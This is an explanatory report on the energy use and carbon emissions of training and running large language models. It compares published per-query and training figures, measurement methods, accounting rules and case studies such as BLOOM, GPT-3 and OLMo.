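# The carbon footprint of training and running large language models, and whether compression can reduce it

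## What are the carbon costs of training and running a language model?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token. Tokens are the units of text, often parts of words, that the model reads and writes. The predictions depend on the model's parameters, which are numbers inside the program, usually billions of them. During training, developers run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust the parameters until the predictions improve, which can take thousands of chips and several weeks. Inference is running the trained model to produce an output, which happens every time someone asks a chatbot a question or a piece of software sends the model a document to summarise.

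Training and running a language model both use electricity, and generating it from coal or gas releases greenhouse gases. Researchers add these gases up as carbon dioxide equivalent (CO2e), the amount of CO2 that would cause the same warming, usually over 100 years. The French developer Mistral AI uses this 100-year period for its own accounts in *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025). Emissions from the electricity that runs the hardware are called operational, and those from making, transporting and disposing of chips, servers and buildings are called embodied. *Toward Sustainable Generative AI* (Kim, Yoo and Chung, 2025), a review of the field, reports that many studies find operational emissions make up most of AI's total. That is true on an average electricity grid but much less true on a very clean one.

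### The stages of a model's life

Making the hardware causes emissions before any computation takes place. Each server in the newest part of Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer, holds four Nvidia H100s, a type of graphics processing unit (GPU) common in AI work. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (Léobet, Lavallée and Lorré, 2026) estimates that making one such server emits about 2 tonnes of CO2e. The GPUs account for only a third of that, and the rest comes from the ordinary processors, memory and casing.

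Developers then test different data mixtures and settings on smaller or shorter runs, and some runs fail. Few companies publish the emissions from this work, but the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, has done so for its OLMo models, which have up to 13 billion parameters. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025) reports that 813 development runs together emitted 159 tonnes, about half as much as the final training runs.

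Most published figures describe the final training run, which produces the released model. Developers then fine-tune the model in shorter rounds of training that teach it to follow instructions or do a particular job. These rounds often use reinforcement learning, in which software scores the model's outputs and adjusts its parameters to favour the better ones. Fine-tuning also counts as training, but the number of rounds has grown, and some rely on other models to write practice data or do the scoring. It is therefore harder than it was a few years ago to decide which emissions to attribute to training.

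Then people use the model for months or years, until its developer retires it. The hardware normally stays in use longer than the model. At Jean Zay, the GPUs do five to six years of heavy work and then move to lighter duties, so a model that occupies them for three months accounts for only a small share of the emissions from making them.

The French standards body AFNOR divides the same life cycle differently, into data, design, training, validation, deployment, use and end-of-life. Some of these phases emit very little. A French consortium trained Lucie 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on Jean Zay. Converting its 2.3 trillion tokens of training text into the form the model reads emitted about 15 kg.

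### Why a long answer costs more than a short one

Inference has two phases. In prefill, the chip processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel and saves its intermediate results in the key-value cache so it doesn't have to recompute them. In decode, it must generate the answer one token at a time.

When a language model processes a prompt (prefill), the chip fetches the model's parameters from memory once for thousands of tokens. When the model generates the answer (decode), the chip must fetch them again for each token, and fetching takes longer than the arithmetic that follows. Prefill therefore draws high power briefly, while decode draws less power but continues until the answer is complete.

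Ruf and Detyniecki (2026), in *The Cost of Context*, compared the energy used per input and output token on two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, sampling the GPU's power draw every millisecond. With efficient serving software, one output token used about 850 times as much energy as one input token when the prompt was 1,000 tokens long, and about 750 times as much at 112,000 tokens. With plainer software the ratio was only 150 to 230, because that software used about nine times as much energy on each input token. The tests ran one request at a time. Commercial services process several users' requests together on the same chip (batching), so the real gap is probably smaller because those users share each fetch of the model's weights from memory.

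For a given model and a short prompt, then, energy follows the length of the answer closely. In *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025), a straight line against the number of output tokens explained 99.9% of the variation in energy. Energy also rose almost in proportion to the number of parameters, across models from 0.5 to 14 billion. The kind of model matters for the same reason. So-called reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and on simple multiple-choice questions they used some 543 tokens more per question than standard models, which needed about 38, according to a German study that Science News described in *How much energy does your AI prompt use?*

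When a prompt is very long, reading it can take more energy than writing the answer. *The Real Cost of Context* (Krupp, Calatrava-Nicolas and colleagues, 2026) measured the energy use of a Mistral model with 119 billion parameters, of which 6 billion are active at a time, and fitted an equation to the results. By that equation, a 10,000-token prompt takes about 0.45 watt-hours (Wh) at the GPUs with a 500-token answer and 1.4 Wh with a 2,000-token answer. A 200,000-token prompt with a 500-token answer takes 5.9 Wh, about four-fifths of it for reading the prompt. Part of the energy used to read a prompt grows with the square of its length, because the model compares every token with every other.

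Reading a prompt takes little energy per token, but it can take most of the energy in a request with a long prompt and a short answer, such as a one-line summary of a long report. Ruf and Detyniecki concluded that input tokens remain effectively negligible even beyond 100,000 of them, but in their own measurements, reading a 112,000-token prompt took as much energy as writing about 150 tokens of answer. In *Towards Green AI* (2026), reading the prompt (prefill) took much less energy than writing the answer (decode), except when prompts of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens were paired with answers of at most ten. AI agents also have long prompts and short answers, because they work through a task in many steps and send the model their accumulated history at each one. They may use less energy than the equation implies, since Krupp and colleagues deliberately prevented the server from reusing text it had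 already processed, and real services often do reuse it.

### The basic formula

Almost every estimate of a model's emissions, whether for one query or a whole training run, comes from the same sum:

*carbon = (energy of the computing equipment × PUE × grid carbon intensity) + a share of embodied emissions*

The energy used by computing equipment is its average power multiplied by the time it runs. Multiplying this by power usage effectiveness (PUE) accounts for cooling and power-conversion losses. PUE is a data centre's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses, so a PUE of 1 would mean no overhead. In *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026), the Uptime Institute, which surveys data-centre operators, reported an industry average of 1.52, with new large sites at 1.3 or lower. Google reports 1.09 across its data centres.

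Grid carbon intensity is the number of grams of CO2e emitted per kilowatt-hour (kWh) of electricity supplied, and it varies far more than PUE does. The International Energy Agency's *Electricity 2026* (2026) gives 2025 figures, counting CO2 alone, of 435 g for the world, 170 g for the European Union, 530 g for China and 695 g for India. France's figure in 2024 was about 22 g. A computation moved from France to India uses the same energy if the machines and buildings are alike, but its electricity emits about thirty times as much. Savings in energy and carbon are therefore not always equal.

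The last term accounts for a share of the emissions from making the hardware. Morrison and colleagues spread 463 kg of CO2e per GPU, including its part of the server, over four years, or 13 g per hour of use. The Green Software Foundation's *Software Carbon Intensity (SCI) Specification*, a standard for all software, also combines energy, regional carbon intensity and embodied emissions.

The table below shows two worked examples of the formula. The numbers are round and illustrative. They assume that a chip and its share of the server together draw 1 kW, and that embodied emissions are 20 g per chip-hour.

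| | One query | One training run |
|---|---|---|
| Computing equipment | 0.9 seconds on one chip | 1,000 chips for 1,000 hours |
| Energy of the equipment | 0.25 Wh | 1,000,000 kWh |
| Energy after a PUE of 1.2 | 0.30 Wh | 1,200,000 kWh |
| Operational emissions at 400 g per kWh | 0.12 g | 480 tonnes |
| Share of embodied emissions | 0.005 g | 20 tonnes |
| Total CO2e | 0.125 g | 500 tonnes |

The query's energy use is realistic. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median text prompt to Google's Gemini assistant uses 0.24 Wh, including overhead. Its carbon figure of 0.03 g is much lower than the table's because Google subtracts its purchases of clean power. This gives an intensity of 94 g per kWh, compared with an average of 345 g for the grids it uses.

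Training Lucie 7B took 574,564 GPU-hours, a little over half the illustrative run's total, but emitted only 21.1 tonnes, or 36.7 g per GPU-hour. Most of the difference comes from the French grid. The run used roughly 520,000 kWh, which caused about 11 tonnes of operational emissions on that grid and would have caused about 225 at the world average. When electricity is that clean, manufacturing the hardware accounts for a larger share of emissions. Manufacturing, together with small yearly items such as leaked refrigerant, made up 46% of the annual footprint of that part of Jean Zay. For the OLMo models, which the Allen Institute trained in Texas and Iowa at more than 330 g per kWh, manufacturing made up less than 5%. The two percentages are not strictly comparable, since Léobet and colleagues also counted storage, cooling and power equipment, but the grid explains most of the difference.

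### A cost paid once and a cost paid every time

A training run emits carbon once, while inference emits a little with every request until the model is retired. The ratio between the two therefore depends on how much people use the model. With the illustrative figures above, a model that answers 4 million queries in its lifetime emits half a tonne through inference, a thousandth of its training emissions. If the same model answers 40 billion, inference emits 5,000 tonnes, ten times as much as training.

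Amortisation spreads a model's one-time emissions over all the uses it serves in its life. In *Position*, a paper that calls for life cycle assessment of AI models, Fernandez, Na and colleagues (2026) calculate the emissions of one use as the sum of three parts: the inference itself, a share of the hardware's emissions for the time it is busy, and the emissions of experiments and training divided by the total number of lifetime uses. The third part shrinks towards zero as the number of uses grows. In the example, training adds 125 g to each query if the model serves 4 million queries, and about 0.01 g if it serves 40 billion. A model that is rarely used therefore has high emissions per answer, however efficiently it runs.

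Each model's initial training happens once, but companies replace their models often and may continue training a released one, so a developer's training emissions also recur, though less often than emissions from use. Reasoning models add to the emissions from use because they get better answers partly by doing more computation when they respond.

Compression targets the recurring emissions of a language model by reducing the computing resources needed to run it after training. It has three main forms. Quantisation stores or computes the model's numbers with fewer bits. Pruning removes parameters, or whole parts of the model, that contribute little to its output. Distillation trains a smaller model to imitate the outputs of a larger one. Elsworth and colleagues note that Google already uses quantisation and distillation to serve Gemini. None of the three can undo the emissions of a training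 run that has already taken place, and distillation adds a training run of its own. Any savings come from later use of the model and amount to a fraction of a gram of emissions each time.

How much must people use a model before running it has emitted more carbon than training it did? And can compression reduce the emissions from that use by enough to offset those from training?

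## How are these emissions measured, and why do published figures disagree?

Published estimates of the emissions from one use of a model differ widely. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) compiles 134 estimates of the energy AI uses per task. The 33 for a short chatbot answer range from 0.032 to 3.3 Wh, a hundredfold difference, even after Bahi adjusted them to cover the same equipment. Part of the difference is real, since a model with 8 billion parameters uses much less energy than the largest commercial models. The rest comes from the researchers' methods. Only 22 of the 134 estimates are straightforward measurements. For most of the others, researchers had no access to the machines and calculated the energy from what they could observe or assume.

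### Power sensors on the chip

The most direct method is to read the power sensor inside the GPU. Software can do this through Nvidia's management library, NVML, and data-centre operators often use Nvidia's monitoring tool, DCGM, to collect readings from many GPUs at once. The Boettiger Lab, a research group that runs language models on its own cluster, multiplies the GPU energy from these readings by grid carbon intensity to estimate emissions. CodeCarbon, a free program, combines NVML with RAPL, Intel's power counters for the processor and memory. RAPL updates about every millisecond and the GPU readings only every 20 to 100 milliseconds or so, which is fast enough for an answer that takes several seconds. Single steps inside a model last microseconds, so in *Dissecting Transformers*, Jain, Goyal and colleagues (2025) had to repeat each step many times to measure it.

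A chip sensor doesn't measure the energy used by the rest of the data centre. According to Ritchie's *How much electricity does AI consume?*, GPUs use 50 to 60% of the energy in very large data centres, so a chip-only figure can be little more than half the total. This error is easy to correct with a multiplier.

Unrealistic test conditions cause much larger errors. When Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, ran the 70-billion-parameter model Llama 3.1 70B on eight A100 GPUs, CodeCarbon recorded 4.91 Wh for a 25-token answer. Two measurements of the same model under conditions closer to a busy commercial service found 0.04 and 0.05 Wh for answers more than ten times as long. Both figures come from *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues, 2025), which converted them to a common type of GPU and number format. In the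 Hugging Face test, a model with 15 billion parameters used 4.03 Wh, nearly as much as the one with 70 billion, which suggests that most of the energy went to keeping eight GPUs powered while they had little to do.

### Telemetry from a whole fleet

An operator can meter everything it runs, and Google did this for Gemini. Elsworth and colleagues recorded power at the machines' power supplies for every model behind the Gemini app, including the small ones that classify, rank and route prompts. They multiplied that power by the time each machine was assigned to the job, added energy for idle time and the data centre's overhead, and divided the total by the number of prompts over a day or longer.

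Of the resulting 0.24 Wh, the AI chips used 0.14, the processors and memory 0.06, idle machines 0.02, and cooling and power conversion 0.02. The paper also gives a narrower figure of 0.10 Wh, which counts only the chips in the most efficient tenth of Google's data centres, to imitate a benchmark on busy hardware. This figure is lower because the machines are busier, which accounts for 0.04 Wh of the difference, and because it leaves out the other equipment, which accounts for 0.10 Wh. When Bahi corrected only for the equipment left out, by applying Google's ratio of total to chip energy to the 0.10 Wh figure, the result was 0.17 Wh, still almost 30% below 0.24 Wh.

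Google's method leaves out the internet connection, the user's device, data storage and training. The paper doesn't give an error range or the lengths of the prompts and answers, and nobody outside the company can repeat the measurement.

### Estimates from throughput and server power

Researchers who know which server runs a model, or are willing to assume it, can do without a meter. Oviedo and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, used this formula:

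*energy per answer = PUE × server power × tokens in the answer ÷ tokens the server generates per second*

A server with eight H100 GPUs draws at most 10.2 kW and typically about 70% of that, or 7.1 kW. If it generates 2,300 tokens a second across all users, a 300-token answer accounts for 0.13 seconds of the whole server's time. With a PUE of 1.2, that comes to 0.31 Wh.

The throughput in this example is illustrative, but Oviedo and colleagues also found a median of 0.31 Wh when they simulated 10,000 queries to models with more than 200 billion parameters. They varied answer length, power draw and PUE, and half of the results fell between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh.

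The method's estimates are within about a factor of two of the available measurements. For Llama 3.1 405B, it gave 0.39 Wh. A benchmark that metered only the GPUs found 0.21 Wh, which Google's ratio would raise to 0.36 Wh. For Mixtral 8x22B, another open model, the estimate of 0.06 Wh was clearly too low, since the benchmark measured 0.11 Wh for the GPUs alone. More detailed calculations are more accurate. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026) models a GPU's arithmetic and memory traffic, and its results for models of 8 to 72 billion parameters were within 5 to 27% of measured values.

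All of these calculations require knowing how busy the servers are. Oviedo and colleagues assume the servers are fully loaded. For a whole fleet, they multiply the result by 1.31 to allow for uneven demand, spare machines and networking, which would bring the median query to about 0.41 Wh.

Some free tools, such as EcoLogits, simplify further by estimating energy from the number of parameters and output tokens. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, compared EcoLogits with CodeCarbon readings in 31 test runs and found that measured energy was a median of 0.9 times the estimate. However, as Pathania, Mehra and colleagues (2026) point out in *SEALing the Gap*, a tool that ignores the prompt gives the same estimate however long the input is, so it's a poor guide to long documents. Their own tool is trained on public benchmark data and covers both prefill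 and decode. Its average error was 5 to 7% for models within the size range of that data, but 25 to 32% for larger ones, which probably include many commercial models.

### Estimates from the speed of a closed model

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the size of their main models or the hardware that runs them, but anyone can measure how long the models take to answer. In *How Hungry is AI?*, Jegham, Abdelatti and colleagues (2025) estimated the energy per request by multiplying this time by one request's share of a server's power, and then by PUE. To find that share, they had to guess how many GPUs the model occupies and how many requests those GPUs handle together. They assumed batches of eight. If the real number is sixteen, at the same speed and power, the true energy per request is half their estimate.

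"How Hungry is AI?" estimates that a short query to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, used 0.42 Wh. Outsiders can't check that figure, but the paper's results for open models cast doubt on it. It gives 1.10 Wh for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.25 Wh for Llama 3.3 70B, which has the same number of parameters, mainly because one service responded faster than the other. Its figure for Llama 3.1 405B is 1.99 Wh, more than nine times the GPU benchmark's figure and about five times that of Oviedo and colleagues. A slow service may be running on old hardware, or it may be handling many requests at once, which lowers the energy used per request. Response speed alone can't distinguish between the two.

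The *CLEER Dashboard*, published by the consulting firm Sustainable AI Group in September 2026, tries to avoid guessing batch sizes. The firm tested open models in more than 2,400 runs, totalling over 425 million tokens. For each closed model, it finds the five most similar open models, uses the closed model's published speed to estimate a likely batch size, and estimates energy use from the open models' measured curves. It then accounts for the rest of the server, idle capacity, cooling, and the manufacture of the hardware and buildings.

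*Accounting for Purchased Artificial Intelligence Inference in Corporate Greenhouse Gas Inventories* (Llopis-Garcia, 2026) reports that CLEER's combined uncertainty reaches 62% above the central estimate. That range can't cover a closed model that is unlike any open one, or one that runs on custom chips. Llopis-Garcia's own method also relies on open-model benchmarks, and published estimates that could describe a mid-sized commercial model were 2.4 to 7.2 times its result. For the largest models, published estimates were 0.7 to 1.6 times its result.

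### The main figures on the same terms

OpenAI's figure comes from a June 2025 blog post by its chief executive, Sam Altman. In the passage reproduced by Willison (2025), Altman wrote that "the average query uses about 0.34 watt-hours" and gave no method. Mistral AI published no energy figure, but its study reports emissions of 1.14 g of CO2e for a 400-token answer from its assistant, Le Chat, along with the answer's water use and resource depletion.

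| Source | Figure | Statistic | Answer length | Equipment covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Gemini (Elsworth and colleagues) | 0.24 Wh | Median, by model | Unpublished | Server, idle machines, facility |
| Google, narrow version | 0.10 Wh | Median, by model | Unpublished | AI chips in the most efficient data centres |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT (Willison) | 0.34 Wh | "Average" | Unpublished | Unstated |
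| Microsoft researchers (Oviedo and colleagues) | 0.31 Wh | Median | Median of 300 tokens | Server, facility |
| GPT-4o (Jegham and colleagues) | 0.42 Wh | Mean | 300 tokens | Server, facility |
| Le Chat (Mistral AI) | 1.14 g CO2e | One typical answer | 400 tokens | Electricity, manufacturing |

Excluding Google's narrow estimate, the energy figures range from 0.24 to 0.42 Wh. Bahi takes this as evidence that independent estimates agree once they describe the same kind of service. The agreement is encouraging and rules out the 3 Wh per query that newspapers quoted for years. But it is weaker evidence than it appears, because the Microsoft and GPT-4o figures both rest on assumptions about similar Nvidia servers and OpenAI's has no stated basis. The figures also measure different things, so they shouldn't match exactly.

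The differences in what Google and Microsoft count are fairly small. Without idle machines, Google's figure would be 0.22 Wh, compared with Microsoft's 0.31 Wh. With Microsoft's allowance for a whole fleet included, the figures are 0.24 Wh for Google and 0.41 Wh for Microsoft. Google's figure is 30 to 40% lower either way. Shorter answers, smaller models or more efficient chips could each explain this, but Google hasn't published enough to tell which.

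The choice between median and mean matters more. To produce Google's figure, Elsworth and colleagues calculated the average energy per prompt for each model, ranked the models by it, and reported the average for whichever model served the 50th percentile of prompts. If 60% of prompts went to a small model averaging 0.24 Wh and 40% to a large one averaging 2 Wh, the reported figure would be 0.24 Wh, while the mean over all prompts would be 0.94 Wh. The researchers prefer the median because a small number of very heavy prompts distorts the mean. That is reasonable for describing a typical user, but multiplying the median by the number of prompts will underestimate the total, perhaps badly.

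OpenAI's "average" is presumably a mean. In Microsoft's simulation, answer lengths follow an exponential distribution, whose mean is 1.44 times its median, so a median query of 0.31 Wh implies a mean of roughly 0.45 Wh. If ChatGPT queries varied as much, a mean of 0.34 Wh would correspond to a median of about 0.24 Wh, the same as Google's. The match may be a coincidence, given how little OpenAI has disclosed.

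The length of the prompt and answer has the largest effect on energy use. When Oviedo and colleagues raised the median answer from 300 to 5,000 tokens to represent reasoning models, median energy rose from 0.31 to 3.91 Wh. Jegham and colleagues' estimate for GPT-4o rose from 0.42 to 1.79 Wh for a prompt of 10,000 tokens and an answer of 1,500. Bahi gives 150 Wh for a task given to a coding agent, based on one user's logs. The chat figures in the table therefore describe short conversations in 2025 and don't represent all use of language models in 2026.

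### From watt-hours to grams

A company can count the emissions of its electricity in two ways. Location-based accounting uses the average carbon intensity of the data centre's local grid. Market-based accounting uses the electricity the company contracts to buy, so buying wind or solar power lowers its reported emissions even if the local grid burns gas. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the standard that most companies follow, defines both methods. *GreenPassport* (2026) notes that the protocol also sets rules against double counting and for the "residual mix", the electricity left over once other buyers have claimed their clean power. Newer certificate schemes match purchases to consumption hour by hour, to prevent a company from counting midday solar power against electricity it uses at night.

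Google's published figure of 0.03 g per prompt is market-based. It combines 0.023 g from electricity (0.24 Wh at 94 g per kWh) with 0.010 g for hardware. At 345 g per kWh, the average for the grids Google uses, the electricity emits 0.083 g and the location-based total is 0.093 g, about three times as much. The gap between the two methods widened from 2023 to 2024, as Google's location-based intensity fell by 6%, from 366 to 345 g per kWh, while its market-based intensity fell by 30%, from 135 to 94 g. Most of the apparent improvement came from contracts for clean power. Those contracts may well help to build new wind and solar farms, but they don't change the mix of electricity on the local grid when someone sends a prompt.

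Mistral AI used the location-based method. Its 1.14 g is nearly forty times Google's published figure but only about twelve times Google's location-based one. The remaining difference could come from the model, the grid, the length of the prompts or the hardware. Mistral AI says that making GPUs accounted for a significant part of the total and that it had to approximate those emissions. If the entire 1.14 g came from electricity at the world average of 435 g per kWh, the answer would take 2.6 Wh, several times the estimates for ChatGPT. Mistral AI doesn't say how much of the total came from manufacturing and how much from electricity, so outsiders can't work out how much energy the answer actually took.

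Even the local average can mislead, because data centres aren't spread evenly over the grid. In *Assessing the Carbon Emissions of United States Hyperscale Data Centers*, a Harvard-led study, Guidi, Dominici and colleagues located 403 very large US data centres, 142 of them in Virginia, and linked each one to the power plants in its grid region. Between May 2024 and April 2025 the sites used about 94 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity, almost 60% of it from fossil fuels, and caused more than 52 million tons of CO2. The carbon intensity of their electricity was about 560 g per kWh, 52% higher than the US average of 369 g.

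That estimate covers all computing, not only AI. Guidi and colleagues inferred each site's electricity use from its power capacity and an assumed utilisation of 66%, and they didn't credit companies for clean power purchases. Google's lower location-based figure covers its own data centres, so the two don't contradict each other.

Some operators now generate their own electricity from gas next to the data centre, and a grid average misses that entirely. The Sustainable AI Group makes on-site gas the default in its dashboard, at 640 g per kWh and with a PUE of 1.45. Users can change both settings, and anyone comparing its results with Google's needs to do so. The same 0.24 Wh can then have very different emissions:

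| Source of electricity | Intensity (g per kWh) | Emissions from 0.24 Wh |
|---|---|---|
| French grid, 2024 | 22 | 0.005 g |
| Google, market-based, 2024 | 94 | 0.023 g |
| Google, location-based, 2024 | 345 | 0.083 g |
| Large US data centres (Guidi and colleagues) | 560 | 0.13 g |
| On-site gas (Sustainable AI Group) | 640 | 0.15 g |

All the grid figures in this table are averages, which divide a grid's emissions among everyone who uses it. Averages suit a company's annual accounts, but marginal intensity is the better measure for decisions. It is the emissions per kWh of whichever power plant would run a little more or less if demand changed. If a developer compresses a model and saves 1 kWh in France, the saving is 22 g by the average method. If a gas plant emitting 400 g per kWh would have supplied that electricity, the real saving is 400 g, about eighteen times as much. On a grid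 with surplus wind power at that hour, it could be close to zero. Marginal intensity is harder to establish because it changes through the day and nobody can observe which plant would have run. It is also incomplete for a data centre that draws steady power for decades, because such a large load affects which power plants companies build.

### Sharing out the emissions of the hardware

Each company chooses its own rule for assigning embodied emissions to a request. The usual rule multiplies the machine's manufacturing emissions by the fraction of its working life that the request occupies. Morrison and colleagues calculated 13 g per GPU-hour based on a four-year life, so a query that needs 0.9 seconds of one GPU would be assigned about 0.003 g.

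The estimate depends on how long the GPU is assumed to last and how much it is used. A three-year life would raise the hourly figure to about 18 g. If the GPU is busy only half the time and emissions from its idle hours are assigned to the queries it serves, each query's share doubles. Llopis-Garcia also includes the data centre building, and estimates that for a mid-sized model on an average grid, manufacturing and transporting the server accounts for 2.8% of the inference footprint and constructing the data centre for 1.3%. Jegham and colleagues leave embodied emissions out, arguing that including them without details of the deployment could inflate the estimate.

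The accounting method for electricity also changes manufacturing's share of the total. Google's 0.010 g for hardware manufacturing is about 30% of its market-based total but only 11% of its location-based total. Buying a lot of clean power therefore raises manufacturing's share of a company's market-based emissions, even if its servers stay the same.

Per-query figures of this kind don't add up to the emissions in a company's annual report. Under the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a company that buys servers should report all their manufacturing emissions in the year of purchase, whereas a per-query figure spreads them over the servers' years of service. During a building boom, the annual total will be much larger than the sum of the per-query figures.

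### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models to document each model's known or estimated energy consumption. They must make this information available to the EU's AI Office and national regulators, but need not share it with customers or the public. Llopis-Garcia reads the rule as mainly about training because it appears beside the requirements on training time and computing power, though the wording doesn't settle this. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act in July 2026, left the requirement unchanged.

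Customers face a stricter reporting duty than their suppliers. EU companies with more than 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover must report significant emissions from the goods and services they buy if climate change is material to their business. Under revised standards, from 2027 they are also expected to list cloud computing and data-centre services separately where applicable. As of October 2026, none of Amazon, Google or Microsoft gave cloud customers emissions figures for individual AI models. Many companies therefore multiply their spending by the IT sector's average emissions per unit of spending. In Llopis-Garcia's comparison, this method gave 1.7 to 12.3 times the physical estimate and didn't show whether a model was efficient or wasteful.

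Technical standards exist, but companies don't have to follow them. The G7's *Overview of voluntary industry-led, academic, or multistakeholder initiatives* (May 2026) lists several. Software Carbon Intensity for AI, which extends the Green Software Foundation's general standard, measures emissions per unit of work over an AI system's whole life. The International Telecommunication Union has a life-cycle method, L.1801, and IEEE has a framework, P7100, that also covers water, materials and electronic waste. EcoLogits, also on the list, leaves out training, so two companies could each follow a recognised method and still publish figures that can't be compared. Mistral AI has suggested that governments could make two figures mandatory for every model: the total impact of training it and the added impact of each use. EU rules still allow developers to withhold both from the public.

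## How much carbon does training a large language model emit?

Developers can keep their training figures private, so the evidence comes from a few open projects, some voluntary disclosures and outside estimates. Published figures for the final training run of a large model range from about 25 tonnes of CO2e to more than 150,000. Differences in size explain much of this range, because the biggest runs use several hundred times as much electricity as the smallest. The rest comes from the carbon intensity of the grid and how much of the work the researchers counted.

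### The "five cars" figure

The best-known estimate of training emissions comes from *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019). The paper lists 626,155 pounds of CO2e (284 tonnes) for one item in a table, and 126,000 pounds for an average car over its lifetime, including fuel. Press reports took this to mean that training a single AI model emits as much as five cars.

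The item was a neural architecture search, in which software tries thousands of variants of a model to find a better design. The same table lists 192 pounds (87 kg) for training one ordinary model of the same family. Strubell and colleagues hadn't observed the search, which Google had run on its own chips. They estimated that it needed 274,120 hours of computing, based on the 979 million training steps that Google's researchers had reported and the assumption that each step took as long as a step of a full-size model on eight standard GPUs. They then applied an average data centre's PUE (1.58) and the average carbon intensity of the US grid.

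*Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) reports that the search used 7.5 megawatt-hours (MWh) and emitted 3.2 tonnes, so the earlier estimate was 88 times too high. Patterson and colleagues had inside knowledge of the search, since most of them worked at Google. Google's researchers had searched with a small stand-in task and scaled up only the best designs, but this wasn't obvious from their paper, and the earlier estimate missed it. That mistake accounts for a factor of about 19, and Google's more efficient chips and data centre account for the remaining factor of about 4.7. Developers also don't repeat such a search for every model. Google reused the resulting design to train a chatbot called Meena, and Patterson and colleagues calculate that this saved 48.5 tonnes, 15 times what the search had emitted.

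Outsiders can't check the 3.2-tonne figure, and Google had an interest in reporting a low one. But the "five cars" reading is wrong even without the correction, because Strubell and colleagues estimated that a single training run emitted 87 kg. Emissions from training language models have since passed the mistaken figure of 284 tonnes. Patterson and colleagues estimated that the final training run of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, emitted 552 tonnes, nearly twice as much.

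### BLOOM, one layer at a time

BLOOM is an open model with 176 billion parameters. BigScience, a workshop of more than a thousand researchers, trained it on the Jean Zay supercomputer. *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model* (Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat, 2023) breaks down the model's emissions more fully than any earlier study of a large language model.

| What the total includes | Added | Running total |
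|---|---|---|
| Electricity for the GPUs' work | 24.7 t | 24.7 t |
| Idle power, network, storage and cooling | 14.6 t | 39.3 t |
| Making the servers and GPUs | 11.2 t | 50.5 t |
| The project's other models and experiments | 73.3 t | 123.8 t |

For the first row, Luccioni and colleagues multiplied 1,082,990 GPU-hours by the chip's maximum rated power of 400 W, because they couldn't track actual power draw throughout the run. This is a fair approximation because the GPUs were almost fully busy. The result is 433 MWh, which emits 24.7 tonnes at 57 g per kWh.

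For the second, they measured the part of the cluster that trained BLOOM in three states. With the servers switched off, the network, storage and cooling drew 27 kW. Switching the servers on but leaving them idle added 64 kW, and training added another 109 kW. Keeping the machines ready to compute therefore took 46% of the 200 kW total, an overhead of 257 MWh over the whole run.

These two steps probably overlap, because a GPU's rated power already includes what it draws when idle, so adding idle power counts some electricity twice. Multiplying the measured 200 kW by the 118 days of training gives about 570 MWh and 32 tonnes, compared with 39.3 tonnes in the paper. The difference is small relative to the other uncertainties in this field, but the estimate based on measured power is safer.

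The figure in the manufacturing row is the least certain. Nvidia didn't publish footprints for its GPUs, so Luccioni and colleagues used an outside estimate of 150 kg each, which was a lower bound. For the rest of the server, they used a similar machine's footprint of 2,500 kg. They spread both figures over six years of use.

The last row covers everything else BigScience ran while developing BLOOM. GPU electricity for one trial model, with 104 billion parameters, caused 15.2 tonnes of emissions, about 60% of the figure for the final model. Part of the 73.3 tonnes came from training smaller models, some of which BigScience published for others to use.

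### BLOOM against GPT-3

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, almost the same number as BLOOM, yet its final training run emitted about 20 times as much carbon (502 tonnes against 24.7, both without data-centre overhead). The 552 tonnes above include that overhead. OpenAI measured the power and performance of its GPUs, and Patterson and colleagues calculated the emissions. They didn't have the carbon intensity of the Microsoft data centre that OpenAI used, so they assumed the US average of 429 g per kWh, which is 7.5 times France's 57 g.

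Swapping the grids shows how much of the gap this explains:

| | Energy before overhead | At 57 g per kWh | At 429 g per kWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 433 MWh | 25 t | 186 t |
| GPT-3 | 1,170 MWh | 67 t | 502 t |

GPT-3's training emitted about 20 times as much carbon as BLOOM's, with the grid accounting for a factor of 7.5 and energy use for a factor of 2.7. The 2.7 is too high because GPT-3's energy figure covers the whole server and BLOOM's covers only the GPUs. With idle power and overhead included for both, BLOOM used about 690 MWh and GPT-3 1,287 MWh, a factor of 1.9. BLOOM's lower energy use was partly due to newer GPUs, but most of its emissions advantage came from French electricity.

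The grid can even reverse which of two models emitted more in training. *LLaMA* (2023), the paper that introduced Meta's first models of that name, gives 27 tonnes for BLOOM and 82 tonnes for OPT, an earlier Meta model of the same size, each on its own grid. Those figures imply that training used about 470 MWh for BLOOM and 355 MWh for OPT. On the US average grid that Meta used for its comparison, BLOOM would have emitted about 180 tonnes and OPT about 140. Developers can use the own-grid figures to choose where to train and the US-average figures to choose a training method.

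The Allen Institute trained two versions of its first 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. Training one on LUMI, a supercomputer powered entirely by hydroelectricity, used 149 MWh, which the institute counted as zero emissions. Training the other elsewhere used 114 MWh and emitted 70 tonnes.

### What the final run leaves out

Most developers report only the emissions from the final training run. In the BLOOM project, that run caused 37% of the emissions from GPU electricity, or 41% (50.5 of 123.8 tonnes) when the count includes more sources of emissions.

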